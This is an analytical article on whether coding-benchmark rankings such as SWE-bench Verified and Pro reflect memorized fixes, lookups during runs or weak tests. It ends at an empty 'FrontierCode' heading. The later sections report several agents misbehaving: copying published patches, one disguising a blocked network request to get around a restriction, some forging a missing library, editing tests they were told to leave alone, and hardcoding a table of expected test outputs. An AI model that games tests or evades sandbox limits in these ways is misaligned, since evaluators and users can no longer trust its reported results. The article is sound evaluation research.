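Some issues mention the file, which gives away the answer. After Liang and colleagues removed those issues, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the outside projects.

They also collected 217 newer issues from the SWE-bench projects. This is the most useful comparison because the projects stay the same, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. Its text gives 50% to 68% across the models, while its chart shows 43% to 59%. The averages below come from the chart.

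| Source of the issues | Issues | Average accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 64% |
| Recent issues from the same projects | 217 | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 245 | 50% |

If the chart is right, accuracy drops on issues from outside the benchmark, even when they come from the same projects. Memory of particular tasks fits this pattern well. General knowledge of Django doesn't explain the drop, because it should help with new Django issues too. Verified's clearer task descriptions don't explain it either, since accuracy is only slightly lower on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified. But the drop may also occur partly because recent issues involve files that didn't exist when the model learned the project, which no model could name from memory.

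The gap between Verified and the outside projects ranges from 12 points for an early version of GPT-4o to 22 points for o3-mini, so any benefit from memory is probably uneven and could affect close rankings. On this test, o3 beats Claude Opus 4 by three points on Verified and trails it by one on the outside projects, although a one-point difference is only two or three issues.

Finding the file is also a small part of fixing a bug, so Liang and colleagues tested whether models remembered the code itself. They deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked eight of the models to write them again, given the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the real fix. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 35% on Verified, 18% on the recent issues and 14% on the outside projects. For GPT-4.1, it was 8%, 6% and 6%.

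In the last test, the models saw only the code just before each change and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, GPT-4.1 in 17.4% and o3-mini in 11.7%. These figures are harder to interpret because the paper gives no figures for tasks outside the benchmark, and a model can sometimes guess a one-line change. If being able to reproduce the code helps a model solve the tasks, Verified favors Opus 4 over o3-mini, but none of these tests measures whether it helps.

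### Reciting the fix

In its February 2026 study of Verified, OpenAI looked for memorized solutions in newer models. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to get another model (GPT-5.2's chat version, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash) to reveal what it knew. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

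GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix to Django's login code, including the check for a missing password, which was not in GPT-5's hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from a file in Astropy, an astronomy library. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced a patch that changed Django's username rules.

A recited patch is good evidence that the fix was in the model's training data. It doesn't show that the benchmark was, because later versions of Django contain the fix and any model trained on their code would have been trained on it too. It also doesn't show that the model uses this memory when it works on the task. OpenAI didn't report on what share of tasks its probe succeeded, so the examples can't be used to compare the three models.

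One of OpenAI's examples does connect memory to a solved task. The hidden tests for a Django issue require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail, from memory, that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model solved the task. OpenAI says more generally that models exposed to a problem in training are more likely to solve it, but gives no success rates.

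For *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether the model's answers contained details it had not yet been shown. Every model they tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and recited part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The researchers did not repeat the test on tasks the models could not have seen in training, so some of the apparent memory may be good guesses about file names.

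OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

### A fairer comparison within the same projects

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* that researchers often treat several claims as one. A model may have seen the solution in training, an agent may be able to look it up during the run, or the scaffold may put it in the prompt by mistake. Each claim needs its own evidence, and proving one does not prove that the score went up.

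Yang and colleagues checked nine benchmark configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They could not rule out any of the three leak routes for any configuration, but they confirmed leaks in only four. All four leaks came through the scaffold or evaluation software, and none involved SWE-bench.

They also repeated Liang and colleagues' file test with better controls. They matched each of 199 Verified tasks with another bug fix from the same project, with a similar date, description length and patch size. They dropped any pair in which either description named the file, which left 100 pairs. With three guesses per task, GPT-4.1 found the file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found it for 64% and 57%. Neither difference is conclusive, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23.

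This result makes the original finding less certain, but it isn't evidence that memory has no effect. Liang and colleagues' gap of 16 points for GPT-4.1 lies well inside the new interval. When Yang and colleagues counted only the model's first guess, they also found a 16-point gap, and its interval excluded zero unless they gave every project equal weight. The matched fixes were also public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so if the model memorized some of them, the gap understates the effect of memory. A study would need about 350 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap.

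Yang and colleagues also tried to measure recited fixes, but their automatic scorer detected only one of the five that human reviewers had identified. They treat the question as unresolved, which seems right.

### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether memory raises scores by changing how tasks in Verified looked without changing the bugs. They rewrote each issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it behaved the same way. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the agent's commands and final patch back to the original names, so the official tests still worked. Every model ran in mini-SWE-agent.

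| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 116% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 62% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 81% |

DeepSeek stayed far ahead of both GPT models. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 tasks ahead of GPT-5.1 to three behind, but both leads are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini can't be ranked against the others because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory. Its score fell the most, as one would expect if memory was involved.

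Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Alone, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewriting the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. More than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

The disguise may also make the tasks harder. `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for something that handles database queries, and it would slow down even an engineer who knew Django well. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The tasks came from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that keeps collecting new ones. The model solved 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

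That is some evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve, but the sample is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified. A quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss of that size. The model may also have been less familiar with some of the newer tasks' projects, so it had less familiarity to lose. The drop of 6 to 14 points on Verified probably reflects the loss of both memory of the tasks and knowledge of the famous projects they come from. Knowledge of a project such as Django is useful to people who work on it.

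### Rewriting the request

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) changed the task descriptions but not the code. They compared SWE-bench issues with 718 requests that developers had made to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer described the problem and little or nothing else, compared with only 7% of the benchmark tasks. They then rewrote 381 tasks from Verified and Pro to look like the real requests, and used mini-SWE-agent to run seven models three times on each version.

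Scores fell by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed in first place, and the bottom three models kept their places. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It had been 1.0 point behind Qwen and finished 0.5 points ahead. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen, but the scores in their table imply a shift of only 1.5.

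Memory does not seem to be the main reason for the lower scores. When Kim and colleagues rewrote the tasks in a casual style but kept all the information, no score changed significantly. When they removed the description of what the software should do, success on bug fixes fell by 7 to 9 points, but an engineer would also have more trouble without that information.

Kim and colleagues' result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that rewriting the issue had little effect. If models recognized tasks mainly by the wording of the issue, both changes should have lowered scores more. Models could still recognize a task from its error messages and code samples, which Kim and colleagues left in place, or from the project's files.

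### Fresh tasks

Another way to avoid remembered solutions is to use tasks that are newer than the model. LiveCodeBench does this for programming contest problems. SWE-bench-Live does it for repairs to real software, using a program that automatically finds new issues and sets up the tests. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-bench Goes Live!*).

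The best system Zhang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold, solved 19.25% of the new tasks and 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. They suggest that systems may be overfitted to SWE-bench, but their other results point to the new tasks being harder as at least part of the reason for the gap.

Of the new tasks, 216 come from projects that are also in SWE-bench. The system solved 22.96% of these and 18.89% of the other 1,103, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the drop from 43.2% occurs even on tasks from the shared projects, so knowledge of the projects can't be the main cause. The other possible causes are memory of individual tasks and a difference in difficulty.

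The new tasks vary widely in difficulty. The system solved 48% of those whose reference patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose patch changed three or more files or over a hundred lines. A benchmark with more small fixes would produce much higher scores even if the system had memorized none of the tasks. Epoch AI describes Verified as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. Its tasks also passed a human review for clarity, while a program selected the tasks in SWE-bench-Live.

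Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results by issue date. If exposure in training made a large difference, the model should have done better on issues from early 2024, which had been public for about a year when it came out, than on issues from early 2025. The lack of a trend is evidence against a large benefit from an issue simply being online, but it doesn't rule out one for SWE-bench tasks, which people have copied and discussed far more than ordinary issues.

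Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4-mini give a rough idea of how much memory could explain. In the same scaffold, the model solved 46.8% of Verified, 35.6% of the disguised version and 17.3% of the fresh tasks. The total drop is 29.5 points. The disguise accounts for 11.2 of them, some or all of which could come from memory. Some memory may also have survived the disguise, but harder tasks are the more likely explanation for most of the other 18.3 points.

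The combination of agent and model that led on SWE-bench-Live had also led among these systems on Verified. Zhang and colleagues reran only that combination on Verified with their own settings, so their results don't show whether the others would have kept their places. The order below first place changed even within SWE-bench-Live. SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.3 points ahead of SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 on a 300-task sample but 1.4 points behind on the full set.

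### Tasks with unpublished solutions

Benchmark makers can also write new tasks and keep some of them private, as SWE-Bench Pro does with its set of private startup code. A lower score on such a set could result from the code's absence from the training data or from other differences between private and public code.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks that engineers wrote for codebases they knew well, and keeps 76 of them private. No task could use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. Seven models attempted every task five times each and could earn partial credit. The paper compares the results with the leaderboard of DeepSWE, whose tasks people also wrote from scratch. Four of the models were within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE version 1.1.

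| Model | Rank on DeepSWE | Rank on ExpertCrowd-SWE | ExpertCrowd-SWE score | Attempts with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 2 | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 6 | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 4 | 40.0% | 3.8% |

DeepSeek's 35-point deficit to Opus 5.5 is far too large to be due to chance. Partial credit doesn't explain it, because DeepSeek is also far behind when only full-credit attempts are counted. Its sixth place is less certain, because fifth, sixth and seventh place are statistically indistinguishable.

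Several explanations for the difference in results remain. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for current leading models, which could separate models that do equally well on easier ones. They also gave each model the kind of tools its maker uses, while DeepSWE gives every model the same command line. DeepSWE's tasks have been public since May 2026, so developers of later models could have trained on them, deliberately or not. The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations apply, but it does show that a model's results can differ widely between two benchmarks written from scratch. A changed ranking on new tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that the old ranking depended on memorized public fixes.

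First place is also uncertain. The 3.6-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra isn't statistically significant, and it depends on a scoring rule. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced attempts that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 63.9%, level with GPT-6 Astra.

### Rankings that survive a new test

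The best evidence that model rankings can hold up on a new test set comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Researchers had chosen models by their scores on the old images for years, so the leading models might have become fitted to those images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models largely held, and improvements on the old images came with even larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use of the old test sets had done little to distort the results.

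In theory, repeated submissions could inflate a score a lot. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test with 500 questions and sees the score of each. By reversing the sets that score below 50% and then taking a majority vote on every question, they would get about 64% on average without knowing any of the answers. As a defense, Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes that the organizer report a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old one. Competitors then learn nothing from small lucky gains, and the possible error in the reported best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. This could work for private tasks such as those in ExpertCrowd-SWE, but not for Verified, because developers have the tests and can grade as many attempts as they like on their own machines. It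 also doesn't address solutions already in the training data.

Recht and colleagues' result applies only partly to coding. They tested whether repeatedly selecting models by score had distorted the ranking, while a coding model may have trained on the answers themselves. Their models also differed widely in accuracy. The coding studies agree with their result where the gaps between models are large, as with DeepSeek's lead in the disguised version of Verified. But models only a point apart could easily change order if one gains a few more points from memory than the other.

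*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) addressed unequal preparation by training every model on examples from a benchmark before testing it there. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much better than when the models were tested as released. Differences in preparation may therefore cause much of the disagreement between benchmarks and hide a fairly stable order of models. But coding leaderboards rank models as released, with whatever preparation each has had. Outsiders can't give the leading closed models equal training without their developers' help, and the resulting scores would reflect a model's potential more than the performance of the product on sale.

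A rebuilt Verified would be a more practical test for coding. Its makers would collect new issues from the same 12 projects, match them to the old tasks by patch size and clarity, and run a dozen systems on both sets with the same scaffold. If every system scored lower on the new set by about the same number of points, the new tasks would probably just be harder. If a few systems dropped far more than the rest, memory of the old tasks would be the most likely explanation, and the ranking on the new set would better reflect how the systems handle unseen bugs.

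## Transcript reviews and reruns in closed environments

A model that never saw a fix in training may still find it during the test. The fixes for SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are public, so an agent with internet access can search for them. The test environment also contains a copy of the project, often with a record of every change the developers have made. If the benchmark's makers forget to delete the changes that came after the bug, the agent can find the fix in that record without using the internet.

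A copied patch passes the hidden tests just like an original one, so the score alone can't reveal whether an agent looked up the fix during the run. Researchers can read the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, to see how often it looked up answers. They can also block access to the fixes and run the agent again to see how many points the lookups added.

Training may encourage models to look for existing fixes. Many developers train coding models on practice tasks and reward them when the tests pass. If the fix is already available, a model earns the same reward for finding it as for working it out. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this risk and reports that official SWE-bench environments still contained the fixes. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model took fixes from stored history both in training and on SWE-bench Verified. On another benchmark, FeatureBench,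 it recovered missing code from a second copy of the project left on the machine.

### Cursor's review of 731 transcripts

Cursor measured the effect of lookup on SWE-Bench Pro in 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI reviewer that read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The reviewer saw the task description and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed, so the outcome could not influence its verdict. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of successful runs. Across all runs, including failures, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the stored history in 9%.

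In one SWE-bench Multilingual case, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The installed copy was newer than the fix, so it worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent came across a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and reference patch.

Cursor then reran the benchmark without the stored history and with almost all internet access blocked. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

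These drops are much smaller than the 63% figure might suggest. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks in the open environment, and 63% of that is about 401. If it had been unable to solve any of those by itself, its score would have dropped to 32%. It actually lost about 103 tasks, so it could apparently solve around three quarters of the 401 without help. (This assumes that the transcripts came from the run that scored 87.1%.)

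*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for a leading model, which it doesn't name. The model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. In both studies, three to four times as many successes involved lookup as depended on it.

If a system passes a share $p$ of the tasks, looks up the fix in a share $l$ of those passes, and could have solved a share $h$ of the looked-up tasks unaided, then lookup adds

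$$p \times l \times (1-h)$$

to its score. For Opus 4.8 that is 0.871 × 0.63 × 0.26, or about 14 points. A weaker model that looks up answers just as often gains more, because it could have solved fewer of those tasks itself. This may be why Composer lost 21 points and Opus 4.8 only 14, although Cursor gives no lookup rate for Composer.

### The same 18 systems in a different order

Cursor also tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual in both environments. The table shows nine of these combinations, with their ranks among all 18.

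| Model and effort | Open environment | Closed environment | Rank, open | Rank, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |
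| Opus 4.6, high | 76.1% | 75.2% | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.3% | 74.2% | 18 | 15 |

Composer drops from ninth place in the open environment to last in the closed one, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort climbs from 15th to eighth. Composer leads Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the open environment and trails it by 4.5 in the closed one. Anyone who chose between the two using the open-environment scores would probably have picked the worse one for fixing new bugs.

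The ranks make some of the changes look larger than they are. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 0.3 points and rose seven places because the systems above it lost more. In the open environment, only 4.2 points separate eighth place from 18th. Composer's last place is also uncertain, since Composer is only one point, or three tasks, behind the next system.

However, chance is unlikely to explain Composer's drop of 7.5 points, or about 23 tasks. If two identical runs disagree on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's experiment, their totals typically differ by about six tasks. The same seven configurations lead in both environments, in the same order except that fourth and fifth place swap.

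Closing the environment shrinks the apparent progress between model generations more than it changes the ranking at the top. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment and by 6.0 in the closed one. Raising Opus 4.8's effort from high to maximum adds 8.1 points in the open environment but only 2.8 in the closed one. Much of the extra effort seems to have gone into finding the published fix, or at least to have raised the score that way.

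### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, but its own model, Composer, had the largest loss on Pro, and Jain says that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard Pro score as reliable, which is hard to call self-serving. Cursor does have a less direct interest in the result, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives CursorBench as the example, where Composer 2.5 had ranked higher than elsewhere.

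The closed environment also removed legitimate help. Programmers read documentation, search for error messages, and check a project's earlier history to understand its code. Cursor's agents lost nearly all of this along with the fixes, so part of the drop may come from losing that help rather than from being unable to look up fixes. But Cursor left the public package registries open so that agents could install software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists package archives among the places where a published fix may appear, so agents may still have been able to look up some fixes.

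Jain also notes that lookup attempts increased when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping. The tests used older copies of the SWE-bench environments, from before its maintainers removed later changes from the stored history. Repeating the study with a different prompt and up-to-date environments might show a smaller effect, and possibly a different ranking.

### Datacurve's transcripts

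Datacurve had reported lookup on SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, in the same review that questioned Pro's grading. Its AI judge read about 90 runs per model. According to VentureBeat, the judge found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each taken the fix from the stored history in more than 12% of their runs. Those runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models took the fix about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

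In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk for Datacurve, Shi (2026) gives the same 25% and 18% but describes them as how often the models tried. VentureBeat's version fits the other numbers better, because 12% of 90 runs is about 11, which would be 25% of the passes for a model that passed about half the time. These percentages are also based on few runs.

Datacurve's figures are not enough to correct the published ranking. In OpenAI's April comparison, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Removing 18% of Opus 4.7's passes to account for lookup would lower its score to 52.7% and put GPT-5.5 ahead, but the reruns suggest that Opus could have solved most of the tasks on which it used lookup without it. If it could have solved 70% of them, its corrected score would be about 61%, and it would still rank first. Anthropic may also have blocked lookup in its own test, in which case no correction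 is needed.

Opus 4.6's results are harder to explain. Datacurve found that the model had looked up the answer in a quarter of its passes, yet its score fell by less than a point when Cursor closed the environment. It may have been able to solve nearly all of those tasks on its own, or it may have looked up fewer answers with Cursor's prompt and scaffold. A transcript review and a rerun of Opus 4.6 in the same setup would settle the question, but nobody has published both.

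Artificial Analysis later replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Leaks may have been a reason, but Pro also had faulty tests and top scores that were hard to tell apart. Artificial Analysis soon dropped DeepSWE from the coding index too, and version 2.1 uses neither benchmark, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

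### Did DeepSWE leak too?

DeepSWE's tasks are newly written, so there should be no published fix to find, and VentureBeat reported in May that the benchmark's environments contained only the starting version of each project. A few weeks later, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) acknowledged that if a project had independently added a feature similar to one of the tasks, an agent might have found it in the stored history. Datacurve searched the projects as of 5 June and found no such case, so this design weakness apparently didn't affect any score. Version 1.1 removes the later history anyway.

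Datacurve did publish new scores, and most moved by less than four points. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting went from 70% to 67%, and Opus 4.8 at maximum effort from 58% to 59%, which left the order at the top unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. These changes can't be put down to the history, because Datacurve also repaired outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests. (An outside check, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, had found that four of the 113 reference solutions failed their own tests.)

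Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* reports a separate, unconfirmed story that testers withdrew very low DeepSWE scores for one model after admitting they had let it see the acceptance tests. This story is less well supported because the piece names neither the testers nor the model, and seeing the tests would normally raise a score.

### Closing the environment

Testers differ in how much internet access they block. Epoch AI allows no network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. CAIS warns that its precautions on SWE-Bench Pro, which include blocking GitHub, may not be comprehensive. When testers block only a list of sites, the fix may also be on a site that nobody thought to list.

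SWE-Bench Pro V2 is stricter and blocks all network access except the connection to the model. Before its makers closed the network, Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Cursor, by comparison, found Opus 4.8 using the web in 57% of runs. The models, scaffolds and prompts were all different, so the lower rate doesn't establish that Anthropic trained this behavior away.

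Some agents cheated in other ways once the network was closed. Gemini disguised a forbidden request as traffic to its own model, and the system refused it. Other agents forged a software library that they needed but could not download. Their patches passed in the environment where they had been working because the forged library was still there. V2 therefore grades each patch in a clean copy of the project, where these patches failed. DeepSWE has also used a clean copy for grading since version 1.1.

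The scores on V2 suggest that the best current models no longer need run-time lookup for this kind of task. With the network closed, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. These scores can't be compared with older Pro scores, because V2 also repaired or removed hundreds of faulty tasks. A closed network doesn't stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in training.

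Running agents in a closed environment doesn't fix weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 of V2's tasks and found that the tests for 23 of them would accept a wrong patch. One such patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The audit didn't measure how often agents submit such patches.

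### Passing the tests without doing the job

Two benchmarks try to measure how often agents pass the tests without doing what was asked. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the description implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them to leave the tests unchanged and to stop and report any that were wrong.

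On SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detected the test and returned a special answer.

These rates depend heavily on the setup. On simpler programming problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a strict one. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving it a formal way to flag a problem and quit lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, but Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero. Zhong and colleagues' results measure what models do under unusual pressure, and they don't mean that half of GPT-5's passes on SWE-bench are fraudulent, because SWE-bench normally hides its tests.

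They also show that GPT-5 gamed visible tests at least as often as Opus 4.1 did, although the newer GPT models in Datacurve's transcripts never took a fix from the history. A company's models may avoid one shortcut and use another, so which company a benchmark favors can depend on which shortcuts it leaves open.

When Zhong and colleagues asked AI models to spot the cheating in transcripts from the SWE-bench tasks, the models caught only 42% to 65% of it. Cursor's and Datacurve's reviewers probably did better, because copying from a website leaves clearer traces than a subtle trick in the code, but neither company's account gives a rate of missed cases.

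*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. In the database task, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and the hidden tests use all three in one query. The researchers call the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

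Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so those tests could hardly rank them. The hidden tests separated the agents, with weaker models generally doing worse. Large gaps were more common on larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points for programs whose reference version was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's Codex worked out in advance what each visible test program should output, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible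 tests, so it chose the table over the real compiler.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent built features separately and they did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. "Reward hacking" is a misleading name for this gap between visible and hidden test scores, because an honest but mediocre programmer could produce it too. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. SpecBench is better evidence that easy tests overstate a program's quality than that agents set out to deceive.

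### Is looking up the fix cheating?

A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug, checks it and applies it has done a good job. Writing a new one would waste time and might introduce mistakes. VentureBeat notes that Claude's behavior could count as resourcefulness, and in Cursor's jq example the agent's reasoning was sound.

Whether an agent's behavior counts as cheating depends partly on what it was told. An agent breaks no rule by searching the web if nobody has forbidden it. That differs from the Gemini run in which the agent disguised its request to get around a restriction, and from the ImpossibleBench runs in which models edited tests after the prompt told them not to.

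Looking up answers makes a score less valid whether or not the agent is to blame. People read a SWE-bench score as a forecast of how well a system will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Those bugs have no published answer, so points earned by lookup don't help predict how well the system will fix them. The closed column of Cursor's table, where Opus 4.6 beats Composer, is therefore more relevant to a company with a private codebase.

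Someone who maintains software built on old versions of public projects might reasonably prefer the open score, because many of their bugs have published fixes and an agent that finds those fixes quickly is useful. The open score is still a flawed guide, because every task on these benchmarks has a published fix, while real work includes many bugs that don't. Jain advises deciding which ability a test should measure, setting the access to match, and reporting that access with the result. For benchmarks made of old public bugs, publishing both scores would be even better, because the difference between them is also informative.

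## Whether higher-ranked systems do better by outside measures

With repaired tests and a closed environment, a score is a more accurate record of which patches pass, but it doesn't show whether a project would want them. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are best placed to judge that.

### What maintainers would merge

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) paid four maintainers to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers work on three of its 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written any patch, though they might have recognized an old fix or an AI model's habits.

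The projects had merged all 47 human fixes in real life, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Before this adjustment, the models' average score on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their average acceptance rate, and after it the gap was 24.2 points. With $G$ for the average test score and $M$ for the average acceptance rate,

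$$G - M = 34.9 \quad \text{and} \quad G - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives a $G$ of about 58 and an $M$ of about 23. The average model passed the tests on 58% of the tasks but wrote an acceptable patch for only 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's margins of error ignore the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. Allowing for it, the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

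Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor would revise a patch after feedback. Better prompting might also remove many of the complaints.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it would succeed half the time.

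| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place on the tests to a tie for last in the maintainers' ranking, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. But the top three models' test results were within three tasks of each other, too close to rank them with much confidence. The maintainers' ranking is also uncertain. They accepted patches for so few tasks that the estimated point of 50% success falls at or below the shortest task lengths in the data, and METR warns that the estimates are unstable. The safest reading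 is that the best and worst of the five models are the same by both measures, and that GPT-5 had a weakness that mattered to maintainers but didn't show up in the tests.

### FrontierCode

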